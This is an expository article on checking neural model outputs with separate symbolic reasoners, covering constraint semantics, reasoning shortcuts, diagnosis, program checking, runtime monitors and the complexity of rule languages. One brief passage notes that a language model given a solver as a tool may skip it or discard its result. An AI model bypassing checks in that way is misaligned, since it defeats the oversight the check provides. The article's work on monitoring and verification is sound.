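# Checking neural model outputs with separate symbolic reasoners

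## What a separate symbolic check is

A symbolic checker is a program that tests the output of a trained model, such as an image classifier or a language model, against explicit rules. People write its inference rules by hand, and no part of it learns from data. Symbolic checking belongs to neurosymbolic AI, a field that combines neural networks with explicit representations such as logic and programs. *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, by Mättas, Järv and Tammet, counts a system as neurosymbolic only if its symbols have defined meanings and take a direct part in training or inference, for instance by checking a result. This definition excludes a language model that only retrieves documents.

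A check has four steps. First, the model produces an output, such as a set of labels, a plan or a paragraph. An interface then translates that output into symbols that logical rules can refer to. Next, the checker tests the symbols against its rule set, which is all the constraints and definitions it uses. Finally, the check returns a verdict of approve, reject or abstain. It abstains when it has no answer, for example because time ran out or a sentence had two possible translations.

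What follows a rejection depends on the surrounding system. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, define the released answer ŷ for an input x by two cases:

ŷ = f(x) if f(x) satisfies the constraints, and ŷ = g(x) otherwise.

Here f is the neural model and g is a conventional solver that searches for an answer that satisfies the rules. In the fuller design, the model is first told which rules it broke and tries again, and the solver is called only when the attempts run out. Where no such solver exists, a person may have to handle the case.

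### A road scene with three labels

Take a camera model that looks at one region of an image and scores three labels: TrafficLight, Red and Green. The interface turns each score into a yes or a no, for example by comparing it with a cut-off of 0.5. The rule set has three members:

- Red implies TrafficLight.
- Green implies TrafficLight.
- Not both Red and Green.

All three are integrity constraints: rules that every acceptable output must satisfy, and that serve to reject outputs and not to infer missing facts.

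Suppose the model outputs yes for TrafficLight and Red, and no for Green. The first rule applies because Red is on, and it holds because TrafficLight is on too. The second holds because Green is off, and the third holds because only one colour is on, so the checker accepts the output. Now suppose the model outputs yes for all three. The first two rules still hold, but the third fails, so the checker rejects the output and can report which rule was broken.

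Trained models do produce such pairs. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning with Requirements*, show a video model that labelled a traffic light red in one frame and both red and green in the next. The "not both" rule is one of 243 constraints over 41 labels that Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, wrote by hand for driving videos. Of these, 214 forbid two labels from applying together. The full set allows about 5 million label combinations out of roughly 2.2 trillion. The team deliberately left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because pedestrians sometimes cross elsewhere, and a checker with that rule would reject accurate descriptions of them.

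Four of the eight possible answers in the three-label example satisfy the rules. Each of these four is consistent, meaning that it can be true together with the rule set. A consistent answer can still be wrong, as when the model reports a green traffic light but the lamp is red. A statement is entailed when it is true in every situation that the rule set and the stated premises allow. For example, the premise Red entails that TrafficLight is on and Green is off.

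A sound checker never approves an output that breaks the formal rules it was given, and a complete checker approves every output that satisfies them. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. With three yes/no labels, it is easy to get both. When rules involve arithmetic, the checker is often an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas with arithmetic and other theories can be satisfied. These solvers may time out. Some checkers also issue a certificate, a record that a simpler program can verify. For example, the assignment "Red on, TrafficLight on, Green off" certifies that Red is consistent with the road rules.

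Evaluations of whole systems also use "soundness" for an empirical rate, which can be confusing. This measured soundness is one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. One wrong approval in 100 decisions gives 99%, which does not prove that the next approval will be correct. Recall is the share of correct outputs that the checker approves, so low recall means that the system rejects many correct outputs.

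### Rules that check and rules that infer

The same rule can be used to test data or to infer new facts, a difference database researchers dealt with long before anyone attached rules to neural networks. Suppose a company requires every employee to have a manager, and a clerk adds Mary to the records with the manager field empty. A relational database normally treats its records as complete, so anything missing from them is false. Under this closed-world assumption, Mary has no manager, and the database rejects the entry. An ontology, which is a formal description of the concepts in a domain and their relations, usually makes the open-world assumption that a missing fact is unknown. Given the same rule and record, a reasoner infers that Mary has some unnamed manager and reports no error.

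Motik, Horrocks and Sattler (2009), in *Bridging the Gap Between OWL and Relational Databases*, illustrate the difference between checking and inferring with a tax register in which each person must have a social security number. Users of the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard language for ontologies, often expect a check but get an inference. For example, one biological ontology contains an axiom meant to ensure that only certain types of object have names. If a named object has no recorded type, an OWL reasoner infers that it has one of the permitted types, so the axiom catches no mistakes.

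Reiter (1988), in *On Integrity Constraints*, argued that the trouble arises because such a rule describes the permitted states of the database, while an ordinary axiom describes the world. Two obvious definitions of satisfying a constraint fail on small cases. If records need only be consistent with the constraint, Mary's entry passes, because she might have a manager whom nobody wrote down. If records must entail the constraint, an empty database fails, because some unrecorded employee might lack a manager. Reiter's alternative requires, in effect, that every employee on record also have a manager on record.

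Designers can use both readings in one rule set. Motik and colleagues let them mark some axioms as ordinary and others as constraints. If "every student is a person" is an ordinary axiom and "every person has a social security number" is a constraint, the reasoner infers that the students Peter and Paul are persons, then flags only Paul, whose number is missing. Formally, the constraints must hold in every minimal model, roughly every smallest set of facts that satisfies the data and the ordinary axioms. Under this definition, a constraint can miss a gap in the data. For example, if the data record that Ian is a vegetarian and eats soup, they satisfy the constraint that vegetarians eat nothing meaty, even though nobody has recorded what is in the soup. To catch the gap, the designer must rewrite the constraint to require a record that the soup is meat-free.

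The road scene raises the same problem if the model returns only the labels it found. Suppose it returns only Red. On the closed reading, TrafficLight is off and the output breaks the first rule, whereas on the open reading, TrafficLight follows from Red and the output is consistent with the rule. Giunchiglia and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in ROAD-R by defining a prediction as a yes or a no for every label. The checker then has one fully specified situation to test, so a prediction is consistent with the rules exactly when it satisfies them.

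Symbolic checking has other precursors besides databases. Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, recorded the reasons for each of a reasoning program's beliefs, so that a contradiction could be traced to the assumptions that caused it. In Reiter's 1987 theory of diagnosis, a diagnosis is a minimal set of faulty components that would explain why observations conflict with the description of a working device. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed in 1989 that a program could check another program's result on a given input without establishing that the other program is correct on all inputs. Their proposal is the closest of these to checking a neural network, because networks rarely have a general proof of correctness.

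### Rules in other parts of the system

Rules can also enter a neural system before its output is finished, and much of the literature uses the word "constraint" for all of these uses. Oneto, Navarin and colleagues, in *Neuro Symbolic AI and Complex Data*, give the general form for rules used in training. The training procedure looks for network parameters θ that minimise

L(θ) + λ Σₖ φₖ(θ),

where L is the ordinary error on the task, φₖ measures how far the predictions violate rule k, and λ sets the price of a violation. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) defines one such penalty as proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability that labels drawn according to the model's scores satisfy the rules.

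Suppose the scores in the road scene are 0.9 for TrafficLight and 0.6 for each colour. Independent draws from those scores satisfy the three rules with probability 0.592, so the penalty is about 0.52 (with the natural logarithm and a factor of one). Training pushes the scores towards a smaller penalty, but the network could still produce the same scores on a new image, and a cut-off of 0.5 would then switch on all three labels. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, warn that a network may not obey such knowledge after training. In a function-fitting case in *ENFORCE* (2025), the penalty removed every violation of a lower bound and improved accuracy, but upper-bound violations remained at 4%.

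A constraint layer inside the network offers more, because it changes the answer to make it comply. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *CAffNet* that their layer enforces affine constraints, which are linear conditions with a constant term, on every input. *PiShield* (2024) describes a layer that accepts logical formulas or linear inequalities and adjusts any predictions that break them so that they comply. Engineers can train a network with this layer or attach it to a finished model. When attached to a finished model, the layer is a separate program with explicit rules, much like a checker, but it repairs outputs that a checker would reject. Given the output with all three labels on, the layer must switch at least one off, and the rules alone do not determine whether Red or Green was the mistake. The repaired output then looks like any other, which hides the conflict that a checker's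 rejection would have revealed.

A layer still works better for some constraints. Kong and colleagues accept that building the rule into the network is enough for many continuous conditions, such as probabilities that must sum to one. They reserve explicit checking for discrete rules with global structure. A simple example is the Sudoku rule that the digits in each row must all be different.

Constrained generation applies rules while a language model writes. The model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. As *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) explains, the generator gives probability zero to every token that cannot legally continue the text under a formal grammar. If the implementation is exact, any finished string fits the grammar, but its content can still be wrong, as when a well-formed date is the wrong date. The method also distorts the model's probabilities,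 because it checks only whether each token is legal at that point, without accounting for the likely completions that the token rules out. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), the method gives the string 00000 a probability of 1/2, while the model's own distribution over grammatical strings would give it 1/17. A checker that reads the finished text does not change the model's probabilities, though it may have to reject many drafts.

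Neural network verification tools take the trained weights and try to prove that no input in an entire region can lead to a forbidden output. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists queries with the verdicts SAT and UNSAT; by the field's usual convention, UNSAT means that no counterexample exists. A symbolic checker does not need the weights, but its result covers only a single output, so it has to run again for the next one.

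### Why keep the checker apart

The main argument for a separate checker is that its errors come from different sources than the model's. Kong and colleagues call self-checking circular because a model reviewing its own answer applies the same learned heuristics that produced it. A checker with fixed rules cannot misread an unusual photograph of a traffic light, because it never receives the photograph. It can still fail if a rule is missing or wrong. People may forget or misstate one, and ROAD-R omits the rule that nothing moves towards and away from the camera vehicle at once, because errors in the human labels contradicted it.

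Separation has little value if the model can bypass the check. Kong and colleagues note that a language model given a solver merely as a tool may answer without calling it, state the problem incorrectly, or discard the solver's result. They therefore want every output to go through a check outside the model's control before reaching the user. This requirement seems right for rules that allow no exceptions, and meeting it depends more on the surrounding software than on the logic.

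The other advantage of a separate symbolic check is that its rules are readable. Anyone can read and dispute the rule "not both Red and Green", which is hardly possible with a preference spread over millions of weights. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that explicit rules can still be inspected when the system runs, while a training penalty absorbs them into the network. The rules explain how the check gets from symbols to a verdict, but how the network arrived at those symbols remains unclear. The guarantee also covers the user's actual requirement only if each symbol has the same meaning in the model and the rules.

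That condition is hardest to meet at the interface. For the road scene, the interface can be a hand-written comparison with a cut-off. For prose, it has to translate sentences into logical formulas, a step called formalization, and if a language model does the translating, the arrangement as a whole is only partly non-learned. *CPUNeSy* (2026) describes a system in which a checker controls which of a model's proposed facts and inference steps may enter a store of accepted knowledge. Its mathematical experiments use recorded dependencies in proof libraries, but in its natural-language tasks a model helps extract the facts that the checker then examines.

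Kong and colleagues hold that a system with a learned translator can still certify its results if its checker is sound. But the certification covers only the formula. If the translator turned "unless" into "if", the checker will certify a formula that the sentence never expressed. The rules can also be learned. *NeSySpec* (2026) audits engineering specifications for aircraft with graded axioms trained on fleet data. It reports good detection of incoherent records, with a score of 0.979 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but its rules depend on training data, so it falls outside the definition of a symbolic checker.

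## What a consistency verdict proves and which errors it misses

A model's answer usually describes only part of a situation, so a checker can reach more findings than "breaks a rule" and "breaks no rule". Let P be the premises, which are the facts given in the question or the input, let C be the claim that the model makes, and let M be the rule set. Exactly one of four outcomes then holds, and the road rules supply a case of each:

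- M contradicts P. No situation satisfies both, as when P is "Red and Green".
- M and P entail C. Given the premise Red, the claim TrafficLight is true in every situation that remains.
- M and P entail not-C. Given the premise Red, the claim Green is false in every situation that remains.
- M and P entail neither. Given only the premise TrafficLight, the claim Red is true in some situations and false in others, because the lamp could be green.

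A checker can find the outcome with three tests. It first tests whether any situation satisfies M and P together. If one does, it tests M and P with C, then with not-C. The rules and premises entail the claim if M, P and not-C cannot all hold, and refute it if M, P and C cannot all hold. If both combinations are possible, the claim is open. Each test can be slow when the rules are rich. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial service that tests answers against written policies, have a separate verdict for each of the four outcomes.

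A checker that approves every consistent claim doesn't distinguish entailed claims from open ones, which the rules and premises neither entail nor contradict. Given the premise TrafficLight, it approves the claim that the light is red and, in a separate check, the claim that the same light is green. This is a serious weakness for text, because an invented detail often contradicts nothing. If the rules and premises don't mention the make of a car, a model can name any make and pass. A stricter checker approves only entailed claims, but it withholds approval from many true claims that the premises don't cover. The stricter check is often not an option for image labels, because no stated facts would entail that a lamp is red.

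The first test must come first because contradictory premises entail everything. If no situation satisfies both M and P, then C is trivially true in all situations that do, and so is not-C. Suppose a checker tests only whether M, P and not-C can hold together, and approves C when they cannot. Given "Red and Green", it would approve both the claim that the road is open and the claim that it is closed. A user can cause this by mistake, for instance by giving two incompatible dates. The rules can also contradict one another, so the people who write them should test M alone after every change.

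There is no open outcome when the model gives a yes or a no for every symbol in the rules, as in ROAD-R. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses "entails" and "is consistent with" as synonyms when the assignment is complete. Even then, an output that satisfies the rules can be wrong.

### Which wrong outputs break a rule

Suppose an image classifier has ten yes/no outputs and the only rule is that exactly one must be on. Ten of the 1,024 combinations satisfy it. If a fault flips a single output, either no label or two labels are on, and the checker rejects the result. But a classifier's usual error is to choose the wrong label, such as dog for cat. That error flips two outputs and produces another permitted combination, so the checker never catches it. Many classifiers report only the label with the highest score, so they satisfy this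 rule on every image, however inaccurate they are.

Error-detecting codes have the same limit. If any two permitted combinations differ in at least d places, a check catches every error of up to d − 1 flips. In the ten-label example, d is 2.

Counting the wrong combinations that a check catches can make it look far better than it is. A model with n yes/no labels has 2ⁿ − 1 possible wrong outputs for any image. If k combinations satisfy the rules, including the correct one, the check catches 2ⁿ − k of the wrong outputs. With ten labels and 64 permitted combinations, it catches 960 of 1,023, or 93.8%. The "exactly one" rule catches 1,014, or 99.1%, although it misses every ordinary misclassification, in which the model picks a single wrong label. By this count, the ROAD-R rules for driving videos would miss only about two wrong outputs in a million.

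These percentages would be detection rates if models made every possible error equally often. They don't, partly because they learn from human labels that mostly follow the rules, so they tend to reproduce permitted combinations. Errors also occur together. If six of the ten labels are free and the other four must copy the first four, 64 combinations are permitted. The fifth label has no copy, so an error in it alone always passes. An error in the first label breaks a rule only if its copy stays correct, but a network that computes both from the same part of the image will often get both wrong.

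The value of a consistency check depends on the share of the model's errors that break a rule. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 images and every correct output satisfies the rules. If the checker catches 93.8% of the errors, fewer than 1 in 100 approved outputs are wrong. If it catches 20%, 8 of the 98 approved outputs are wrong, only slightly better than 10 in 100 without a check. Training the model on the same rules can lower the detection rate, because the network may learn to avoid forbidden combinations while still misreading images. Its remaining errors are then mostly ones the checker cannot detect.

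### Rules that do not fix what the symbols mean

The three road rules apply equally to Red and Green, since each implies TrafficLight and the two exclude each other. If a programmer accidentally swaps the two output columns, every red light is labelled green and every green light red. The swap doesn't change which combinations of labels the rules permit, so the checker approves exactly the same images as before. In general, no check against a rule set can detect a relabelling that preserves all the rules.

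Networks can acquire such relabellings in training. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the network reaches correct decisions through concepts that do not mean what their names suggest. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that must stop for a red light or a pedestrian. A network can learn to report pedestrians as red lights and still make the right decision on every training image. The error becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the concepts in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance then treats the pedestrian as a red light it may ignore.

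The same paper shows how to count the shortcuts. Let g be the true concepts in a scene, let α(g) be the concepts that the network reports, and let β be the function by which the rules turn concepts into a decision. The network fits the training data perfectly if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the data.

The intended map, α(g) = g, always meets this condition, and every other map that meets it is a shortcut. The count assumes that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the decision.

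With only the concepts "red light" and "pedestrian", the car example has four kinds of scene. The car stops exactly when at least one of the two is present. The network must report the empty scene as empty, because that is the only one where the car drives on. It can report each of the other three scenes as any of the three that require a stop, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps from actual to reported scenes fit the data, and 26 of them are shortcuts. The ambulance's task adds the rule that, in an emergency, the vehicle stops exactly when a pedestrian is present. Only four maps fit both tasks, and all four identify pedestrians correctly, but three of them misreport the red light in at least one kind of scene with a pedestrian.

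The remedies analysed in the paper include training on several tasks that share concepts and giving the network human labels for some of the concepts. More data of the same kind may not help, since in the driving example the shortcut fits even a training set that contains every possible scene. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) state in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* that shortcuts arise whenever the rules let a model deduce the correct label from concepts with the wrong meaning. They add that this also affects networks trained with a penalty for breaking rules.

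With weaker supervision, a network may satisfy a rule without distinguishing its inputs. Marra and colleagues describe a task with three images of handwritten digits, where the only training signal is that the first two predicted digits must sum to the third. A network that reads every image as 0 satisfies the rule, since 0 + 0 = 0. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) separate such trivial solutions from those in which the network distinguishes its inputs but gives them unintended meanings. A checker that applied the sum rule would approve both kinds of solution.

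Designers can test in advance whether their rules allow reasoning shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the assignment of labels to network outputs as a puzzle and searches for solutions other than the intended one. In its main example, four outputs must receive the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, each used once. The first and last must sum to 3, and so must the middle two. The first output can take any of the four digits, which fixes the last, and the middle two can take the remaining digits in either order, so there are eight solutions, seven of them shortcuts. If a person fixes the second output as 1, two solutions remain (the paper's introduction gives four, but its worked example lists two). Fixing the first output as 0 then leaves only the intended solution.

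A quicker test would look only for pairs of labels that can be swapped without breaking a rule, but it can miss shortcuts. Suppose three outputs must receive the digits 0, 1 and 2, and each output must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. The intended solution is (0, 1, 2), but the rotations (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) also satisfy the rules. The quicker test misses them because swapping any two digits breaks a rule. The full search finds such shortcuts, although the general problem is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution.

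Takemura and colleagues ran the search on eight benchmark tasks. When each label had to be used exactly once, the rules determined the labels in two tasks and left one alternative in each of two more. Two visual puzzles had 3,455 and 5,759 alternatives, and two driving tasks had at least 10,000, where the search stopped. The last four counts probably overstate the ambiguity in real training, because the team derived the constraints from only two to eight synthetic examples per task, and a full data set would rule out more alternatives. Even so, they show that a short list of plausible rules may do little to fix the labels' meanings.

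The risk is greatest for networks that learn concepts indirectly, from final decisions and rules. In ROAD-R, people labelled the concepts, so training tied each output to the concept it names. Checking that this tie holds on new images still requires labelled test data, because a symbolic checker receives only the symbols. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues note that the problem also affects formal verification. A proof that a vehicle always stops for pedestrians is worth little if its "pedestrian" symbol responds to something else.

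### Finding the output at fault

If the rules are right, a rejection shows that at least one output is wrong, but not which one. Reiter's 1987 paper *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* addresses the same question for devices, where a diagnosis names the components that may be at fault.

Reiter's answer uses conflict sets and hitting sets. *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) defines a conflict set as a set of components that cannot all be free of faults, given what is known about the system. A conflict set is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also a conflict set. A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict set. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets, meaning those that would stop being hitting sets if any component were removed.

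To apply this to the road scene, treat each of the three outputs as a component. Suppose the model reports no for TrafficLight and yes for both Red and Green. All three rules fail, and each failure gives a minimal conflict:

- {TrafficLight, Red}, because Red implies TrafficLight.
- {TrafficLight, Green}, because Green implies TrafficLight.
- {Red, Green}, because the two colours exclude each other.

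No single output belongs to all three conflicts, so one error cannot explain the result. Every conflict includes at least one of any two outputs, which leaves three diagnoses. If TrafficLight and Red are wrong, the lamp is green. If TrafficLight and Green are wrong, it is red. If both colours are wrong, there is no traffic light. The checker shows that the model made at least two errors, but choosing among the diagnoses requires further evidence, such as the model's scores or a second camera. The method also assumes that the rules are correct, unless the designer lists them among the suspect components.

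A symbolic checker can have bugs even though its rules are explicit. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed that Reiter's published procedure for computing diagnoses could miss some of them under certain conditions, and they supplied a corrected version with a proof.

Conflicts are often easier to interpret when several models label the same object. If model A labels it a car while B and C label it a truck, the conflicts are {A, B} and {A, C}, and the minimal diagnoses are {A} and {B, C}. Preferring the diagnosis with fewer faults amounts to a majority vote, which is reasonable if the models fail independently. If B and C learned from the same flawed data, the majority may be wrong.

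Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025) built a more selective method in *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*. They trained six object detectors, each on simulated aerial images with different weather conditions, and tested them on 15 image sets with mixed weather. Learned rules first flag detections that look like errors. An optimiser then decides which classes to accept from which model, such as whether to use the fog model's pedestrian detections. It keeps as many labels as possible while limiting how often an object receives two incompatible ones.

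The method improved the F1 score, which combines false and missed detections on a scale from 0 to 1, by an average of 13.6% in relative terms over the best single detector. It also easily beat majority voting, but that advantage disappeared when *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested newer detectors and several ways of counting votes. On unaltered data, the two versions of the conflict-based method averaged 0.63 and 0.64, compared with 0.64 for a plain plurality vote among the models that detected an object and 0.55 for the best single detector. Combining models clearly helped, but resolving their conflicts by optimisation did no better than a well-designed vote.

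The method did better against an attacker who forced three of the six detectors to report the same wrong label. With attacks on 90% of objects, it averaged 0.42, against 0.35 for the plurality vote. Another test paired a detector for ordinary colour images with one for infrared images. The two almost never conflicted on unaltered data, at a rate of about 0.0002. The method then gave the same results as voting, at 0.67, slightly below the infrared detector alone at 0.68. When both models make the same error, there is no conflict for the method to resolve.

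Both papers also made the problem easier by matching detections to real objects using the correct answers, which a deployed system doesn't have. The second paper also removed detections that matched no object. The error-flagging rules in both papers are learned too, so only the rule against incompatible labels fits the definition of symbolic checking.

### When a check can establish the right answer

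For some tasks, a checker can confirm the answer itself. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) develops a theory of such checkers for programs that compute a mathematically defined function. The checker receives an input and the program's answer, and it may run the program on other inputs. It must accept with high probability if the program is correct on all inputs, and reject with high probability if the answer at hand is wrong. If the answer is right but the program fails on other inputs, the checker may accept or reject. The checker's own work must also take less time than computing the function, so it can't just solve the problem again.

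Matrix multiplication is a standard example of how little work a check can need. Suppose a program claims that the product of two n × n matrices A and B is C. The checker picks a random vector r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes about n² steps, while the schoolbook method of multiplying the matrices takes about n³. A correct product always passes, and a wrong one passes with probability at most one half. For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B is the identity matrix, and the program returns rows (1, 2) and (3, 5). The check detects the error when r is (0, 1) or (1, 1) and misses it when r is (0, 0) or (1, 0). The probability that a wrong product passes 20 independent rounds is below one in a million, whichever errors the program tends to make.

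A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research awards, describes program checking as a compromise between verifying a program, which is hard, and testing it, which gives no mathematical guarantee. Program checking applies only where someone can write down what makes an answer correct. A sorted list must be in order and contain the same items as the original, and a plan must reach its goal through permitted steps. Nobody has an equally exact definition of what makes an image show a red light. A correct answer must meet the conditions in the road rules, but a wrong answer can meet them too. Whether correctness can be fully defined matters more than whether the answer came from a neural network or an ordinary program.

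A specification can also cover only part of what users want. A checker may confirm that a delivery plan visits every address without showing that it is the shortest. For some optimisation problems, the program can supply a certificate that its answer is optimal. In linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, the solution to a related "dual" problem bounds how good any answer can be. If the proposed answer reaches that bound, a checker can prove it optimal with simple arithmetic.

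### What a monitor can enforce during a run

When a system acts over time, a checker may also have to decide before the run is complete. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a monitor that watches a single run and can only halt it can enforce only safety properties. A violation of a safety property becomes definite after finitely many steps, and nothing the system does later can repair it.

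"Never send a message after reading the secret file" is a safety property. The monitor records whether the system has read the file and, if it has, halts the system before it sends a message. "Every request eventually receives an answer" is not a safety property, because an answer could still arrive later, and halting the system would prevent that. Adding a ten-second deadline turns the requirement into a safety property. A monitor can then detect a missed deadline, but it still cannot produce the answer.

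Other requirements concern more than one run. Suppose a lender requires that two applicants who differ only in name receive the same decision. A monitor that sees only one run cannot enforce this rule, because checking it requires comparing both decisions. Nor can it enforce a required accuracy of 99%, because accuracy is measured over many decisions.

Schneider's result sets an upper limit on what a monitor can enforce. A monitor may fail to enforce even a safety property if it cannot observe or block the relevant step. The limit applies only to monitors that can do nothing but halt. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker later showed that monitors which can suppress, insert or replace actions can enforce more. The fallback solver in the design by Kong and colleagues provides this extra power.

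In robotics and reinforcement learning, a shield is a monitor that blocks or replaces an agent's unsafe actions. Marra and colleagues point out that its guarantees depend on assumptions about perception and the environment. A shield may correctly enforce "do not drive towards a pedestrian" at every step, but if the camera model misses a pedestrian, the shield will let the car continue. When perception is uncertain, the designer may have to settle for a bound on the probability of a violation.

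## How expressive the rules can be before checking becomes too slow

A program can test the three road rules instantly. A refund policy needs a more expressive rule language, one that can handle dates, exceptions and statements about every item in an order. Each addition lets people state more of their requirements, but it can also slow the checker or even keep it from ever finishing.

In their classic account of this trade-off, *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, Levesque and Brachman (1985) argued that if a program reasons automatically and correctly, either people must be limited in what they can express or some questions may take unlimited effort. First-order logic, which adds "every" and "some" to the logic of "and", "or" and "not", is so expressive that no algorithm can decide in every case whether one sentence follows from others. An ordinary database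 can express much less, but a program can answer questions about it by looking up and counting records.

More expressive rules take longer to check because they can leave information incomplete. A writer can state that a river passes through one of two towns without specifying which, but a mapmaker has to show which one. Each such "or" leaves two cases to consider. In an example from Brachman and Levesque (2005), 30 either-or pairs of linear equations produce about a billion systems to solve if a program takes the cases one at a time.

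A small addition to a language can make reasoning hard. Levesque and Brachman studied a language for descriptions such as "a person whose every friend is a doctor". The task was to decide whether everything that fits one description must also fit another. In the simplest version, the time grows with the square of the descriptions' length. They then added one operator, which allows "a person whose every *male* friend is a doctor". They proved that this makes the problem at least as hard as deciding whether a propositional formula is always true. The operator requires reasoning by cases, because either the person has a male friend, who must then be a doctor, or the person has none.

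Nebel (1988) extended the result to two existing systems, one of which researchers had believed to be both complete and fast. He concluded that this kind of reasoning is intractable for any non-trivial description language, which turned out to be too pessimistic. Reasoning remains fast in OWL 2 EL, a later standard used for large medical vocabularies. It allows conditions such as "some friend is a doctor" but omits those such as "every friend is a doctor".

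### Three tasks with the same rules

The cost also depends on what the checker has to do with the rules. Callewaert, Vandevelde and Vennekens (2025), in *VERUS-LM*, describe a system that uses one rule set for eight kinds of reasoning. Three tasks matter most for checking a model's output:

- testing a complete output, in which every symbol has a value;
- deciding whether a partial output can be completed without breaking a rule;
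- deciding whether the rules and premises entail a claim.

Suppose a model schedules meetings A, B and C for the morning or the afternoon and reports whether the director will attend. There are three rules:

- A and B are at different times.
- B and C are at different times.
- If the director attends, A and C are at different times.

Given the complete output "A in the morning, B in the afternoon, C in the morning, director absent", the checker substitutes these values into the rules and finds that all three hold. This takes time proportional to the length of the rules.

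Suppose the model has so far output only that the director will attend. This breaks no rule yet, so a checker that looks only for broken rules would accept it. But B must have a different time from both A and C, and there are only two times, so A and C must have the same time. The third rule forbids this if the director attends, so all eight ways of filling in the times fail, and the checker should reject the partial output.

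The same search determines whether the rules entail a claim. They entail that the director is absent, because no acceptable output has the director present. They leave open whether A is in the morning, because one acceptable schedule puts A in the morning and another puts it in the afternoon.

Computer scientists classify such tasks by how the worst-case effort grows with the size of the input. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. It is in NP if a program can verify a proposed solution in polynomial time, even though finding one may take much longer. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would yield polynomial-time algorithms for all of them, and most researchers doubt that any exists. For co-NP-complete problems, a counterexample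 serves as an easily verified proof that the answer is "no". PSPACE-complete problems need only polynomial memory but, as far as anyone knows, may take exponential time. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives a correct answer for every input.

For propositional rules, testing a complete output takes linear time, deciding whether a partial output can be completed is NP-complete, and deciding entailment is co-NP-complete. ROAD-R's check is fast despite its 243 rules because every prediction is complete.

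*A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) considers rules written as a list of clauses, where each clause is an "or" of symbols and negated symbols. With such rules, a program can quickly decide whether a partial output will comply however the blanks are filled, because it only has to check that each clause already contains a true part or is trivially true. It is hard to decide whether at least one way of filling the blanks complies.

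These classifications describe the worst case and do not predict typical running times. With 40 blanks there are about a trillion possible completions, but a good solver rarely tries them all. In the meeting example, putting A in the morning forces B into the afternoon and C into the morning, which conflicts with the third rule. Starting with A in the afternoon fails in the same way, so the solver needs two attempts instead of eight. Marra and colleagues note that solvers for propositional logic can handle problems with millions of variables. Levesque and Brachman worried that nobody could say what an average problem looks like, so good average performance is little guarantee that the next problem will be solved quickly. Their objection is still fair where a checker must answer by a deadline.

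### A comparison of rule languages

Published complexity figures either treat the rules as fixed and count only the growth of the data, or let the rules and the data grow together. The two can differ greatly because the number of comparisons for any one rule is a fixed power of the number of records, but that power rises with the number of variables in the rule. For example, testing a rule about every pair among 1,000 records takes about a million comparisons, and testing a rule about every group of five takes about 10¹⁵.

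The table lists worst-case complexity, with the kind of complexity labelled for each figure. The figures for SHACL with recursion come from *Common Foundations for Recursive Shape Languages* (Ahmetaj, Boneva and colleagues, 2026), and the rest are standard results. SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, is a web standard for testing graph data, in which each record links two items by a named relation. Datalog is a language for applying Horn rules, which have the form "if all of these hold, then so does that", to a finite set of objects.

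| Rule language | What people can express in it | Cost of checking | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and type checks | Permitted names, types and ranges | Complete output: linear (rules and data) | Malformed records and commands |
| Horn rules and Datalog | If-then rules with a single conclusion, including chains such as "reachable from" | Entailment of a fact: polynomial (fixed rules), exponential (rules and data) | Access rights, dependencies |
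| Full propositional logic | Any combination of "and", "or" and "not" over a fixed list of symbols | Complete output: linear; completion: NP-complete; entailment: co-NP-complete (all for rules and data) | Image labels, product configuration |
| OWL 2 profiles (EL, QL, RL) | Class hierarchies and selected kinds of relation | Consistency: polynomial (rules and data) | Medical vocabularies, access to databases |
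| Full OWL 2 | Classes with negation, alternatives and counting | Consistency: complete for nondeterministic doubly exponential time (rules and data) | Detailed models of a domain |
| SHACL without recursion | Required fields, permitted values and counts in graph data | Validation of given data: polynomial (rules and data) | Data quality |
| SHACL with recursion | Conditions that refer to themselves | Validation: polynomial or NP-complete, depending on the meaning of recursion (the same for fixed rules and for rules and data) | Chains of approval or trust |
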